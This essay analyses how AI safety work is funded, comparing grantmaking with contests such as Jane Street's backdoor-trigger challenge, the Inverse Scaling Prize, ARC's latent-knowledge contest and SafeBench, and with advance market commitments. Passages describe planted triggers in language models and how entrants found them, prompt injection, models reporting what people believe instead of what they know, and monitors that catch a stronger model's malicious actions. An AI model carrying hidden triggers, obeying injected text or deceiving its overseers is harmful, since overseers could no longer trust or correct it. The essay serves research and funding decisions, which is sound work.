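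The second argument doesn't account for how the reward for tailoring a proposal depends on the acceptance rate. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and tailoring raises a score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Tailoring then improves the average applicant's chances by 1.5 percentage points at a fund that accepts 7.5% of applicants, 4 points at one that accepts half, and about 1 point at one that accepts 95%. On these assumptions, more money would make tailoring more worthwhile until funders were accepting about half of all applications, and less worthwhile after that. If the money also drew in new applicants, acceptance rates might not rise.

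### Funding what grantmakers can assess

Grantmakers' backgrounds can also shape the field. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, shut down in 2025 after the main safety funders turned it down. Its head complained that funders prefer research on AI governance to political advocacy because they are mostly researchers themselves. He estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and that grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every person with a political background. He also said that almost none of the grantmakers had made grants outside the effective altruism movement.

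He had an obvious interest in the matter, and Open Philanthropy gave him other reasons. It doubted his group's political skills and lobbying record, and said that donors had little money for lobbying organisations, whose tax treatment is less favourable. The ratio is also not evidence of bias unless one knows what it should be. But his explanation is plausible, and it would apply even to sensible and honest funders. One donor, an early cryptocurrency investor, chose to fund projects that bring people into alignment research because he felt better qualified to judge those. This is reasonable for one donor, but if every donor does the same, work that none of them understands will get no funding.

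The same donor found people to fund by joining online communities, getting to know promising members and offering them a year's support. Personal contact gives a grantmaker information that an application form leaves out. Sempere followed up on some grantees who had seemed to produce nothing and found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. But personal contact also favours people who are already well connected. Sempere declined to evaluate five more of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants because of perceived conflicts of interest, so even an outside evaluator had ties to about a sixth of the grants.

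Close networks also make a panel less useful than it looks. If six judges make independent errors, averaging their scores removes 83% of the error variance. If half of each judge's error variance comes from a view that all six share, averaging removes only 42%. The second panel's judges would agree with each other more, so a funder that judged panels by agreement would prefer that panel.

### Written criteria and discretion

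As a remedy, the advocate proposed that funders publish a scoring rubric in advance. He had used such rubrics for years to allocate money for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for getting its clients health insurance. When he suggested the same for AI policy, one grantmaker objected that groups scored on meetings with congressional staff would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. The advocate replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and that few groups would bother to fake a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant.

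Rubrics work well for housing because an occupied apartment is close to the outcome the funder wants. A meeting is much further from a safer world, and somebody still has to judge whether the meeting was good, but a rubric at least shows where that judgement comes in. The Long-Term Future Fund has instead used a single overall score, from −5 to +5, and approved grants whose average score passed a threshold, most recently reported as 2.9. An applicant can't tell from this score what would have earned a higher one.

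The main defence of discretion is that a judge can notice gaming that a fixed formula would reward. A formula based on R-Judge's headline score would pay for a program that labels every record "unsafe", while a grantmaker who looked at the program for five minutes would reject it. This protection depends on how closely grantmakers look, so it weakens when one person has to allocate many millions of dollars. It also depends on applicants being unable to predict exactly what will impress grantmakers, which makes it harder for honest applicants to plan their work.

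The two approaches can be combined. The advocate himself wanted grantmakers to be free to overrule a rubric if they wrote down why. A funder could also have a second grantmaker score a random sample of applications without seeing the first one's scores, and have someone other than the forecaster decide which predictions came true. Neither check would show whether the research had reduced risk, but both would show the funder how much its judgements depended on who made them.

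## Contests that paid for a defined result

A contest is pull funding that anyone can compete for. AI safety has had several contests since 2022, and they differ mostly in how much the organisers had to decide after receiving the entries. Organisers can simply check whether an entrant has found a hidden phrase, but a panel has to judge whether a new benchmark would be useful.

### Finding a planted trigger

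In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors (hidden triggers, also called trojans) in three language models. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of GPU time planting them in copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $40,000 to $60,000. Entrants could download the models, query them remotely, inspect their internal activity and practise on a much smaller model.

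According to Jane Street's own summary, relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model, three fully solved the first of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. The trigger for the first main model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules.

The organisers knew the right answers because they had planted them, but they still had to make some judgements. The practice model's official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it reply with the golden ratio. Jane Street found that a general mention of pi often set it off too, which the firm had not intended. An entrant who reported "mention pi" would have found a real trigger but not the official one. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved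 all three main models, which conflicts with the firm's summary. He had expected a password or code that would prove he was right, but there wasn't one.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a stricter design. The contest uses seven small models that look statistically alike. One is a teaching model with a published trigger, five are decoys, and one has a live trigger that the organisers have not disclosed. Before launch, they published a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the answer but lets anyone check it later, so they cannot change the answer after seeing the entries. They would still have to decide whether to pay someone whose trigger works but differs from theirs.

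Jane Street's contest rewarded answers, but a funder would probably care more about methods. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports solving some of the models by examining their internals after prompting had failed. It also identifies the models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which the organisers had not disclosed. Anyone who knew that could compare the altered models with the public original. A tester checking a company's new model would usually have no clean copy for comparison and wouldn't know whether there was a trigger to find. Decoys, which are models without a trigger, help with the second problem because organisers can then penalise false alarms.

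The contest did produce a useful measurement. Two of three planted backdoors survived a public search by people with full access to the models. The contest might well have happened without any interest in safety, since Jane Street also publishes puzzles to recruit. It wrote of an earlier puzzle, in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, that anyone who could solve it had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm.

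### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize combined a measured result with a judgement about its importance. Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text. Larger models do this better, and they usually do better at other tasks as well. In inverse scaling, performance on a task instead gets worse as next-word prediction improves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), written by the contest's organisers, describes next-word prediction as a proxy for what people want from a model. On a task with inverse scaling, the proxy improves while the model gets worse at what people want, so the contest was in effect a search for Goodhart's law in language models.

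The contest opened in June 2022 under FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation. It offered up to $250,000 in prizes, with one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each, and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, an argument for the task's importance, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. Reviewers judged entries by six criteria.

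| Criterion | Required for a third prize | Required for the grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Performance falls fairly steadily with size | It falls at every step |
| Generality | The trend appears in some public and some private models | It appears in every model tested |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the failure harms someone or sheds light on models | A very convincing case, with major implications for research or deployment |
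| Novelty | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and instructive |
| Coverage | Several versions and phrasings of the task | Almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | The trend is weaker when someone rebuilds the task from its description | It is at least as strong |

A second prize required everything in the middle column and some of the last. Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 5, and the organisers then decided.

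Several of the rules guarded against gaming. An entrant could test thousands of questions on GPT-3 and keep the ones on which larger models happened to fail, so the organisers reran the entries on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't use. An entrant could also produce perfect inverse scaling by swapping the true and false labels, so the organisers paid people to answer a sample of the questions. On the winning tasks, these people's answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time.

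One of the permitted measures was easy to exploit. It compared a model's confidence on a neutral question with its confidence on a version meant to reveal a bias, and counted a growing gap as inverse scaling. Suppose the two questions are unrelated and, as models grow, confidence in the right answer rises from 1 to 2 to 3 on the first and from 1 to 1.5 to 2 on the second. The models improve on both, but the gap grows from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The organisers noticed this and asked anyone using the measure for a strong justification and control experiments, and none of the winners used it.

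The contest received 99 entries over two rounds, including some resubmissions. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' announcement of the results, reports over 80 distinct entries. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. They had found that robust inverse scaling was rare, that many tasks showing it felt niche, and that many datasets covered only minor variations on one template. McKenzie and colleagues add that no entry made a strongly compelling case that the failure would matter in the real world.

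The 11 prizes were worth $55,000, or 22% of the advertised pool. Pull funding should pay out less when nobody delivers the best result, and a panel that felt obliged to spend all the money would have bought something worse. But the prizes nearly went unpaid. The money was to come from the Future Fund, which depended on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt two weeks after the contest closed, when the entrants had already done the work. Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $49,500 to support the prize.

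### How the winning tasks fared on larger models

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, and on the last it simply rose. The table also includes results for OpenAI's GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues report for six of the tasks.

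| Task | What the model had to do | Performance as PaLM grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Fell | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help to answer a question | Fell | Good |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | Fell | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command instead of obeying it | Fell | – |
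| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Fell, then partly recovered | – |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a different ending | Fell, then partly recovered | Poor |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Fell, then partly recovered | – |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | Fell, then partly recovered | Near perfect |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Fell, then rose strongly | – |
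| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and not by its outcome | Fell, then rose strongly | Perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rose | Near perfect |

A question from NeQA illustrates the likely reason for the reversals. The model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A small model answers at random and is right half the time. A medium-sized model links beagles to dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it is nearly always wrong. A larger model does account for the "not", and its accuracy rises again. Wei and colleagues proposed this explanation, that some models do an easier task instead of the real one, but did not test it.

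On four of the six tasks where the trend reversed, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues say that a reversal doesn't mean a task is solved, and that the best model on NeQA was still close to guessing. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend became flat or U-shaped on the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling. When the example also included its reasoning, models of every size got almost all of Modus Tollens right.

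The correct answer to every question in Modus Tollens was "Yes", a flaw that neither the tests on private models nor the human checks revealed. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 55% on every question scores 100%, and one that gives it 45% scores zero, so a slight shift in a model's preference for one word could look like a collapse in its ability to reason. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think it explains why scores were usually close to 100% or to zero.

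The prize therefore paid mostly for a description of the models then available, and that description was incomplete even at the time. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, two months before the contest opened, but the organisers could not test it. Entrants met the criterion honestly, but it called for a trend across the models tested, and the organisers cared about models beyond that range. This is an extremal risk in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

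The datasets still proved useful. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) reused ten of them to study how performance changes during training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine to test whether models do worse when they reason for longer. Performance mostly stayed flat or improved, although it fell on new tasks written for that paper. The most durable finding is that a trend among smaller models may reverse in larger ones, for better or worse, which matters for forecasting risk. But that finding came from testing the winning entries on another company's models, and the contest could not have paid any entrant for it.

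Researchers also continue to find cases where smaller models beat larger ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports this in a minority of comparisons among models that handle both images and text. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which small models do better, and traces the effect to how the models were prompted. It treats the small models' advantage on all 115 as a sign of a systematic problem, but the problems were selected because small models did better on them.

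Older results can also stay in use after they stop being accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Hindsight Neglect as its example of inverse scaling, more than three years after GPT-4 answered every question correctly. One reader of the contest results pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had been trained against such mistakes or had improved without that training, and suggested keeping half of the tasks secret to test future models.

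Prompt injection seems the most likely to remain important. McKenzie and colleagues singled it out as a problem likely to persist because models receive instructions and untrusted text in the same form, and the AgentDojo results from 2026 support their prediction. But programmers were already publicising the attack in September 2022, between the contest's two rounds, so the prize can't be credited with discovering it.

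Other researchers had found inverse scaling without a prize. The best-known case was TruthfulQA, on which larger models at first gave fewer true answers. That trend had reversed too by the time Ren and colleagues tested chat models in 2024. Their own finding on sycophancy came from running an existing test on many models. The contest still probably sped up the search, because it gave entrants free computing credits, feedback between rounds and a chance to co-author the final paper. These benefits may have mattered more than the cash, which averaged $556 per entry.

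A funder who wanted a lasting result could have split the payment, giving each winner $2,500 at once and another $2,500 if the trend held on a much larger model. On the PaLM results, four of the 11 would have received the second payment, bringing the total to $37,500. This would have encouraged entrants to look for deeper problems, although the second payment would have come later and depended partly on what AI companies did next.

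### Proposals that survive a counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest that involved no measurement. ARC asked for ways to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report the information it has. In ARC's standard example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system predicts footage of a diamond, although the information behind that prediction may include the fact that the diamond is gone. The goal is for the system to report that fact when people ask.

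Training the system on questions that people can already answer, the obvious approach, could teach it either to report what it knows or to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both behaviors score perfectly in training, because they differ only when people are mistaken, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

An entrant proposed a training method, and ARC looked for a counterexample. This was a coherent story in which someone follows the method and the system still learns to say what people would believe. One natural proposal is to penalise complicated ways of answering, in the hope that honesty is simpler than imitating a person. ARC's counterexample is a system that represents the world in terms very different from ours. Translating its knowledge into human language could take more computation than imitating a human observer, so the penalty would favour imitation.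 The story didn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample ARC had already published, even if ARC then found a new one.

This test is unusually hard to game, since a proposal can't be tuned to an argument that nobody has thought of yet, and anyone can read the counterexample and dispute it. Its weakness is that a method could survive because ARC failed to think of a counterexample, and a method that ARC rejected might still work well in practice. Outsiders can also find the result hard to follow. ARC thought existing counterexamples covered one entrant's two rough ideas, and the entrant posted the ideas under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, to ask why.

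The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had advertised prizes of up to $50,000 but, as with the Inverse Scaling Prize, the organisers found many entries worth rewarding and none worth the maximum. They reported that several proposals contained ideas or counterexamples new to them, and that they were surprised by the number and quality of the entries. They also wrote that most entries explored approaches they had already considered, and that they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

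The similarity between entries reduced what the money bought. If 20 people independently have the same idea, the twentieth adds almost nothing to the first, and a funder that already had the idea gains only some evidence that it hasn't missed an obvious solution. The contest did put the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in contact with people who could think usefully about its problem, which is valuable when such people are scarcer than money, but it didn't produce a solution. ARC later described a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption that things are independent, as central to its approach.

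ARC's contest also produced a rare attempt to work out counterfactual credit. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one prizewinner estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by another participant, Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value, a rule that gives each contributor their average contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the prizewinner comes first, he has half a chance of the idea, and Viteri's comment adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, his comment alone yields nothing. Viteri's average contribution is therefore

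(½ + 0) / 2 = ¼.

The prizewinner asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of the prize, and believed it had done so. That split assumes Viteri would not have had the idea himself, which is debatable, since he won $10,000 for his own proposal in the first round. It also leaves out everyone else whose work the two had read. It shows that even the people involved could only guess who deserved credit for a single idea.

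The entrants included Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says that ARC would have awarded him $15,000 if his board seat had not made him ineligible. Unlike grantees, entrants risked doing unpaid work. Before ARC set a closing date, one potential entrant worried about spending days on a proposal only to find that the contest had ended, and said that a firm deadline would make it easier to find the time.

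### Prizes for new benchmarks

SafeBench left the most to its judges. The Center for AI Safety ran it from March 2024 to April 2025 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, and according to *$250k in prizes*, the announcement of the competition, it sought benchmarks that "empirically assess AI safety". Entries could address robustness, monitoring, alignment or uses of AI for safety. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* lists six criteria:

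- the benchmark clearly assesses the safety of AI systems
- progress on it would be beneficial
- it can register small differences
- it is practical to evaluate
- it is neither too easy nor too hard
- it comes with working code

An assistant could check the last of these in an afternoon. Assessing the second requires solving the whole problem of measuring safety research, and the contest left that to a panel.

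The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that SafeBench attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded all of its prize money to eight of them. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. Unlike the two earlier contests, SafeBench gave out its top prizes. The entries may have been better, but a panel that compares entries with one another can always pick a best one, even if none would meet a fixed standard.

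At least two of the three top winners have found users. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran AgentDojo, the prompt injection test, in their 2026 comparisons. Cybench tests how well an AI system can carry out hacking tasks. A team of computer science students built it under several Stanford professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

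Both benchmarks were in use before the panel announced its winners in April 2025. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* says that the company and ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The US AI Safety Institute published tests based on AgentDojo in January 2025, and Anthropic reported Cybench results for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in February. The benchmarks' use since the award is therefore good evidence that the judges recognised useful work, but very weak evidence that the prize caused any useful benchmark to be built.

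The prize sizes support the same conclusion. The table shows the money each contest awarded per entry, which is roughly what an entrant could expect to win without knowing how good the other entries were.

| Contest | Entries | Money awarded | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | $556 |
| Latent knowledge | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | $250,000 | about $2,500 |

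A person can write a proposal for ARC in a few days, and $1,391 might be enough to make that worthwhile. A benchmark like AgentDojo or Cybench takes a team months, and the expected winnings from a one-in-twelve chance of a prize would cover very little of their pay. Most SafeBench entrants must have had another reason to build a benchmark, such as a publication, and entered it because doing so took little extra work.

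A prize can still help after good work is done, by drawing attention to it or paying for its upkeep. If the Center for AI Safety had mainly wanted to get new benchmarks built, it could have accepted short proposals first, paid the best teams to build them, and kept part of the money for the benchmarks developers were using two years later.

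## Proposals for very large prizes and purchase commitments

None of these contests paid out more than $274,000. In 2026, as the field waited for money from the founders and staff of AI companies, several people proposed much larger pull funding. One plan, written for Manifund's essay prize, called for a safety prize of $100 million or more for reaching a difficult target that the public could understand, but didn't specify the target. The plan also included rolling bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results, such as a working benchmark or a reproduction of a paper's central claim. Donors would also promise to subsidise AI companies' use of interpretability or audit tools that met a specification.

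*AI safety prizes* (Oscar Delaney, 2026) considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". A diverse panel of safety researchers would award it only if they were highly certain that someone had succeeded. Delaney was more hopeful about purchase commitments for hardware. In August 2026 the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, appealed to the new AI philanthropists with a list of pull-funding schemes worth $10 billion to $12 billion. The schemes range from $12 million for water-safety sensors to several billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine, and none concerns AI safety.

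In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) asked what result would deserve a billion-dollar alignment prize. He said in the appendix that funders would be excited to pay for a well-designed prize, but that someone first had to compare research agendas and work out what was worth rewarding. He knew of fewer than ten people doing this, even part-time.

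Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 16 hours on the idea later that year. Its researcher started from a guess that the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics had attracted 7 million hours of work in about 20 years. An alignment prize that attracted a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, would cost about $5,700 an hour if the prize were $1 billion and about $570 an hour if it were $100 million. The researcher later doubted the comparison, because the Millennium problems carry a prestige among mathematicians that an alignment prize might lack. Cost per hour is also a strange measure of a prize, because it is lowest when the research fails. If nobody wins, the funder pays little more than the cost of running the contest.

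People like these proposals partly because they seem to need fewer grantmakers, which may be true of one large prize with an easily checked target but is doubtful for bounties. A funder might spend $100 million on 500 bounties of $200,000, receive five submissions for each one it pays, and need three days of an expert's time to check each submission. The checking would take 7,500 days, or about 34 people for a year, so each person would handle about $3 million. In 2025 the three grant investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team handled about $46 million each, roughly fifteen times as much. Delaney expects AI systems to help judge prizes in future, which would let each person handle more money.

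### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier whose version meets a published specification. The economist Michael Kremer suggested it in 2000 for vaccines against diseases that mostly affect poor countries. Once a firm has paid for research and a factory, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A firm that expects this will build a factory that is too small, or none at all. Donors can prevent this by committing to a price before the firm invests.

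The first commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the scheme in 2009. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) and *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Dalberg, 2013) describe the design.

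1. The donors published a specification called a target product profile. Among other things, it covered which strains a vaccine had to protect against and how manufacturers had to package it.
2. An independent assessment committee decided whether a vaccine qualified, so donors couldn't change their minds after a firm had invested.
3. Firms offered ten-year supply contracts. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised a certain share of those doses secured the same share of the $1.5 billion.
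4. Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine paid up to $3.50 a dose. The fund added another $3.50 until it had paid out the firm's share.
5. The firm then had to supply the rest of the doses at no more than $3.50.

Suppose a firm promises 20 million doses a year, a tenth of the total. It secures $150 million of the fund, enough to top up the price of about 43 million doses.

| Part of the contract | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
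|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 43 million | $7.00 | $300 million |
| After the top-up | 157 million | $3.50 | $550 million |
| Whole contract | 200 million | $4.25 on average | $850 million |

The top-up raises the firm's revenue by about a fifth, and most of the benefit comes from its timing. At 20 million doses a year, the firm receives the entire subsidy in a little over two years, while it is still recovering the cost of its factory. The third step matters because, if the donors had offered only a subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, more slowly.

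### What the vaccine commitment achieved

By 2020 three vaccines had come to market and more than 150 million children had received one, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The plan for a $100 million safety prize credits the commitment with saving all of these lives. But Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, say that nobody knows whether or when the vaccines would have arrived without it, and that evidence of the vaccine's value does not show that the commitment was valuable.

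Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked Joel Tan to check this. He found that the result held up against three other comparison vaccines, but suspected that the estimated health gain was too high because the disease had already been declining in poor countries.

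Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation based partly on interviews with 57 people, found that the commitment helped increase supply and speed up uptake, but couldn't attribute the results to the commitment alone. Fifty-three Gavi countries introduced the vaccine in its first six years, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine. But by March 2015 Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion of other money on the pneumococcal vaccine, more than the $851 million that had come from the commitment. Earlier campaigns and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) had helped as well.

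Dalberg's evaluators modelled whether the subsidy was necessary. They estimated that, with enough demand, a low-cost manufacturer could have earned a return of 10% to 20% without it, which would have been enough to attract investment. A high-cost manufacturer would have needed a higher price. GSK, one of the two suppliers, also seems to have started planning a large factory before discussions of the commitment began. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors should err on the side of paying too much, because people would die if firms refused the offer. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 is better than $2 if there is even a 4% risk that firms will refuse the lower price.

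They also argue that the commitment would have been worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption, which is too generous. If the commitment accounts for the whole difference from rotavirus, its $1.5 billion bought each year of healthy life for about $125, leaving aside Gavi's other spending. If it accounts for a tenth of the difference, each year cost about $1,250, which is above the WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective programme in the poorest countries.

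The evaluations found that the commitment did very little for invention. Two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage development when donors chose the disease, and Boston Consulting Group found almost no effect on the pace of research. Gavi's final evaluation, published after the scheme ended in 2020, reached a similar conclusion about the other vaccines in development. It also found shortages in the first three or four years and little price competition, although the commitment had probably increased coverage. The shortages arose partly because Gavi held back some contracts to attract a third manufacturer, which slowed the first two manufacturers' expansion. The third qualified only in 2019, after it had also received substantial push funding.

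The vaccine case therefore offers more support for spreading a tool that already works than for inventing one. However, buyers of AI audit tools have different interests from buyers of vaccines. Kremer and colleagues suggest making countries pay part of the price, as a test of whether a product that meets the specification is also useful. A health ministry wants a vaccine that prevents disease, but an AI company may prefer an audit tool that finds few problems, so making it pay part of the price could favour the most lenient supplier. The company could also run a subsidised tool and ignore the results. A funder could avoid some of these problems by paying independent auditors to use the tool and by requiring the tool to find flaws that the funder had planted.

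### What the evidence on prizes shows

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for Open Philanthropy, found surprisingly little research on the question. Only one study tried to establish whether prizes with a target set in advance cause more innovation. It covered agricultural shows in England between 1839 and 1939, where one additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. There is stronger evidence that prizes affect what researchers study. A study of 405 scientific awards found that topics with a prizewinner had about 40% more publications in the following five to ten years than similar topics without one. These awards were for past work, though, and more publications on a topic don't necessarily mean faster progress.

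The most famous prize successes came after or alongside failures. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could complete a 142-mile desert course, and no car finished. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, for landing a privately funded spacecraft on the Moon, expired without a winner. The judges of another XPRIZE, for new kinds of food, declined to award the grand prize because no team was good enough. When no one wins, the funder keeps the prize money, but the teams still bear their costs.

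Advocates often say that prizes attract far more money than they pay out. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, says they often attract several times the prize money. Kudymowa and colleagues collected some estimates of this ratio without checking them.

| Prize | Entrants' spending per dollar of prize money |
|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight | 10 or 40, depending on the source |
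| DARPA Grand Challenge | 50 |
| Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge | 10 |
| NASA Centennial Challenges | about 3 |
| English agricultural shows | about 3 |

Estimates of a prize's leverage, the money it attracts divided by its value, vary widely. Two sources differ by a factor of four on the Ansari prize, the usual example. The estimate for DARPA's race was published in 2004, so it must describe that year's race, which nobody finished. Some advocates claim leverage of 33 for a $100 million carbon removal prize because the participating companies raised $3.3 billion while it ran, but that total includes whatever investors would have given them without the prize. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that large prizes typically attract 2 to 10 times their value, and suspect that people study unsuccessful prizes less often.

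Even an accurate leverage figure would be a poor measure of the benefit. Twenty-six teams pursued the Ansari prize, and if they all spent money solving the same problems, the duplicated spending would count as leverage. In AI safety, much of the entrants' money might also come from other safety funders. Suppose a $100 million prize attracts $500 million of work, but $400 million of that would have gone to safety research without the prize. The real increase is $100 million, so the leverage is 1 rather than 5.

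Publicity is expensive too. Kudymowa and colleagues quote an estimate that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 or more to run properly. They found that the size of a prize was only weakly related to the attention it received, and recommend spending more on prestige than on very large cash awards. A commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* agreed, saying that organisers underestimate the work of finding entrants and that a large prize matters less than people think.

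### Which safety problems suit a prize

According to Delaney, prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when the organisers want publicity and can get it. If the winner is obvious, a funder should pay that team in advance. Publicity can bring in more effort than the cash alone would, but it makes prizes a poor choice for sensitive subjects.

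Delaney's most promising candidate is compute verification, or checking what AI chips are used for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for fitting data centres with devices that would let them run existing AI models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests a prize for a working prototype or a commitment to buy a set number of devices. A specification could give the maximum price, the servers the device must fit, the largest acceptable slowdown in ordinary use, and how long it must withstand a paid team of attackers. Engineers could measure the first three in a laboratory. The attack test is less conclusive, because a government that wanted to train a model in secret might try harder than any paid team, but a device can still visibly fail it.

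A good specification can also weaken the case for a prize. In the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Jason Crusan says that in his experience at NASA, fixed-price contracts worked best when the agency could specify deliverables and deadlines, and prizes when it could describe a problem and private companies might want the solution for their own reasons. If only a few hardware companies could build a verification device, a funder might do better to hire two of them. Buying devices achieves little unless governments or companies agree to install them.

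Nobody knows how to write the specification for alignment. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe. Engineers can test a verification device on the chips it has to work on, but an alignment method has to work on systems that may not exist yet. Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong and King Lear problems also apply to any list of behaviours that a system must show in tests.

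Delaney's panel would replace the specification with expert judgement, so entrants would have to guess what would convince the experts. Rethink Priorities warns that outsiders may not devote much time to a problem if winning depends on five alignment researchers liking the answer. If the panel insists on near certainty, it may never pay, and entrants who expect this will stay away. The most likely winners may also be AI companies, which have the most advanced models to study. A prize of $1 billion is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its listing, so it would hardly change what the company does. Delaney expects many small advances, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly.

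Interpretability falls in between. As the Jane Street contest showed, judges can check whether someone has found a planted trigger. But the field changes quickly, and a large prize can tie people to a declining method. A prize for improving sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can understand, would have done this, because researchers have since lost much of their enthusiasm for them. The FTX Future Fund suggested a prize for completely reverse engineering a network the size of GoogLeNet, an image recognition system from 2014, but it would be hard to define "completely". A prize for picking out the tampered models in a large set would let entrants use any method, including ones not yet invented.

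Policy research meets these conditions least well. Delaney points out that judging a policy idea can be harder than having it, whereas checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one. Publicity might also do harm if a proposal depends on quiet negotiation between governments.

### Bad targets and their remedies

Win conditions are easy to get wrong, as one of Delaney's own examples shows. For research on controlling untrusted AI systems, he suggests a prize for a supervisor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and within a computing budget. He doesn't mention false alarms. If the rules counted only the malicious actions caught, a supervisor that flagged everything would win. R-Judge's headline score has the same flaw. Organisers could limit false alarms and pay people to look for other loopholes before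 announcing the prize. Rethink Priorities recommends offering a prize only for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that the intended entrants like, and that a sceptic has tried to find flaws in.

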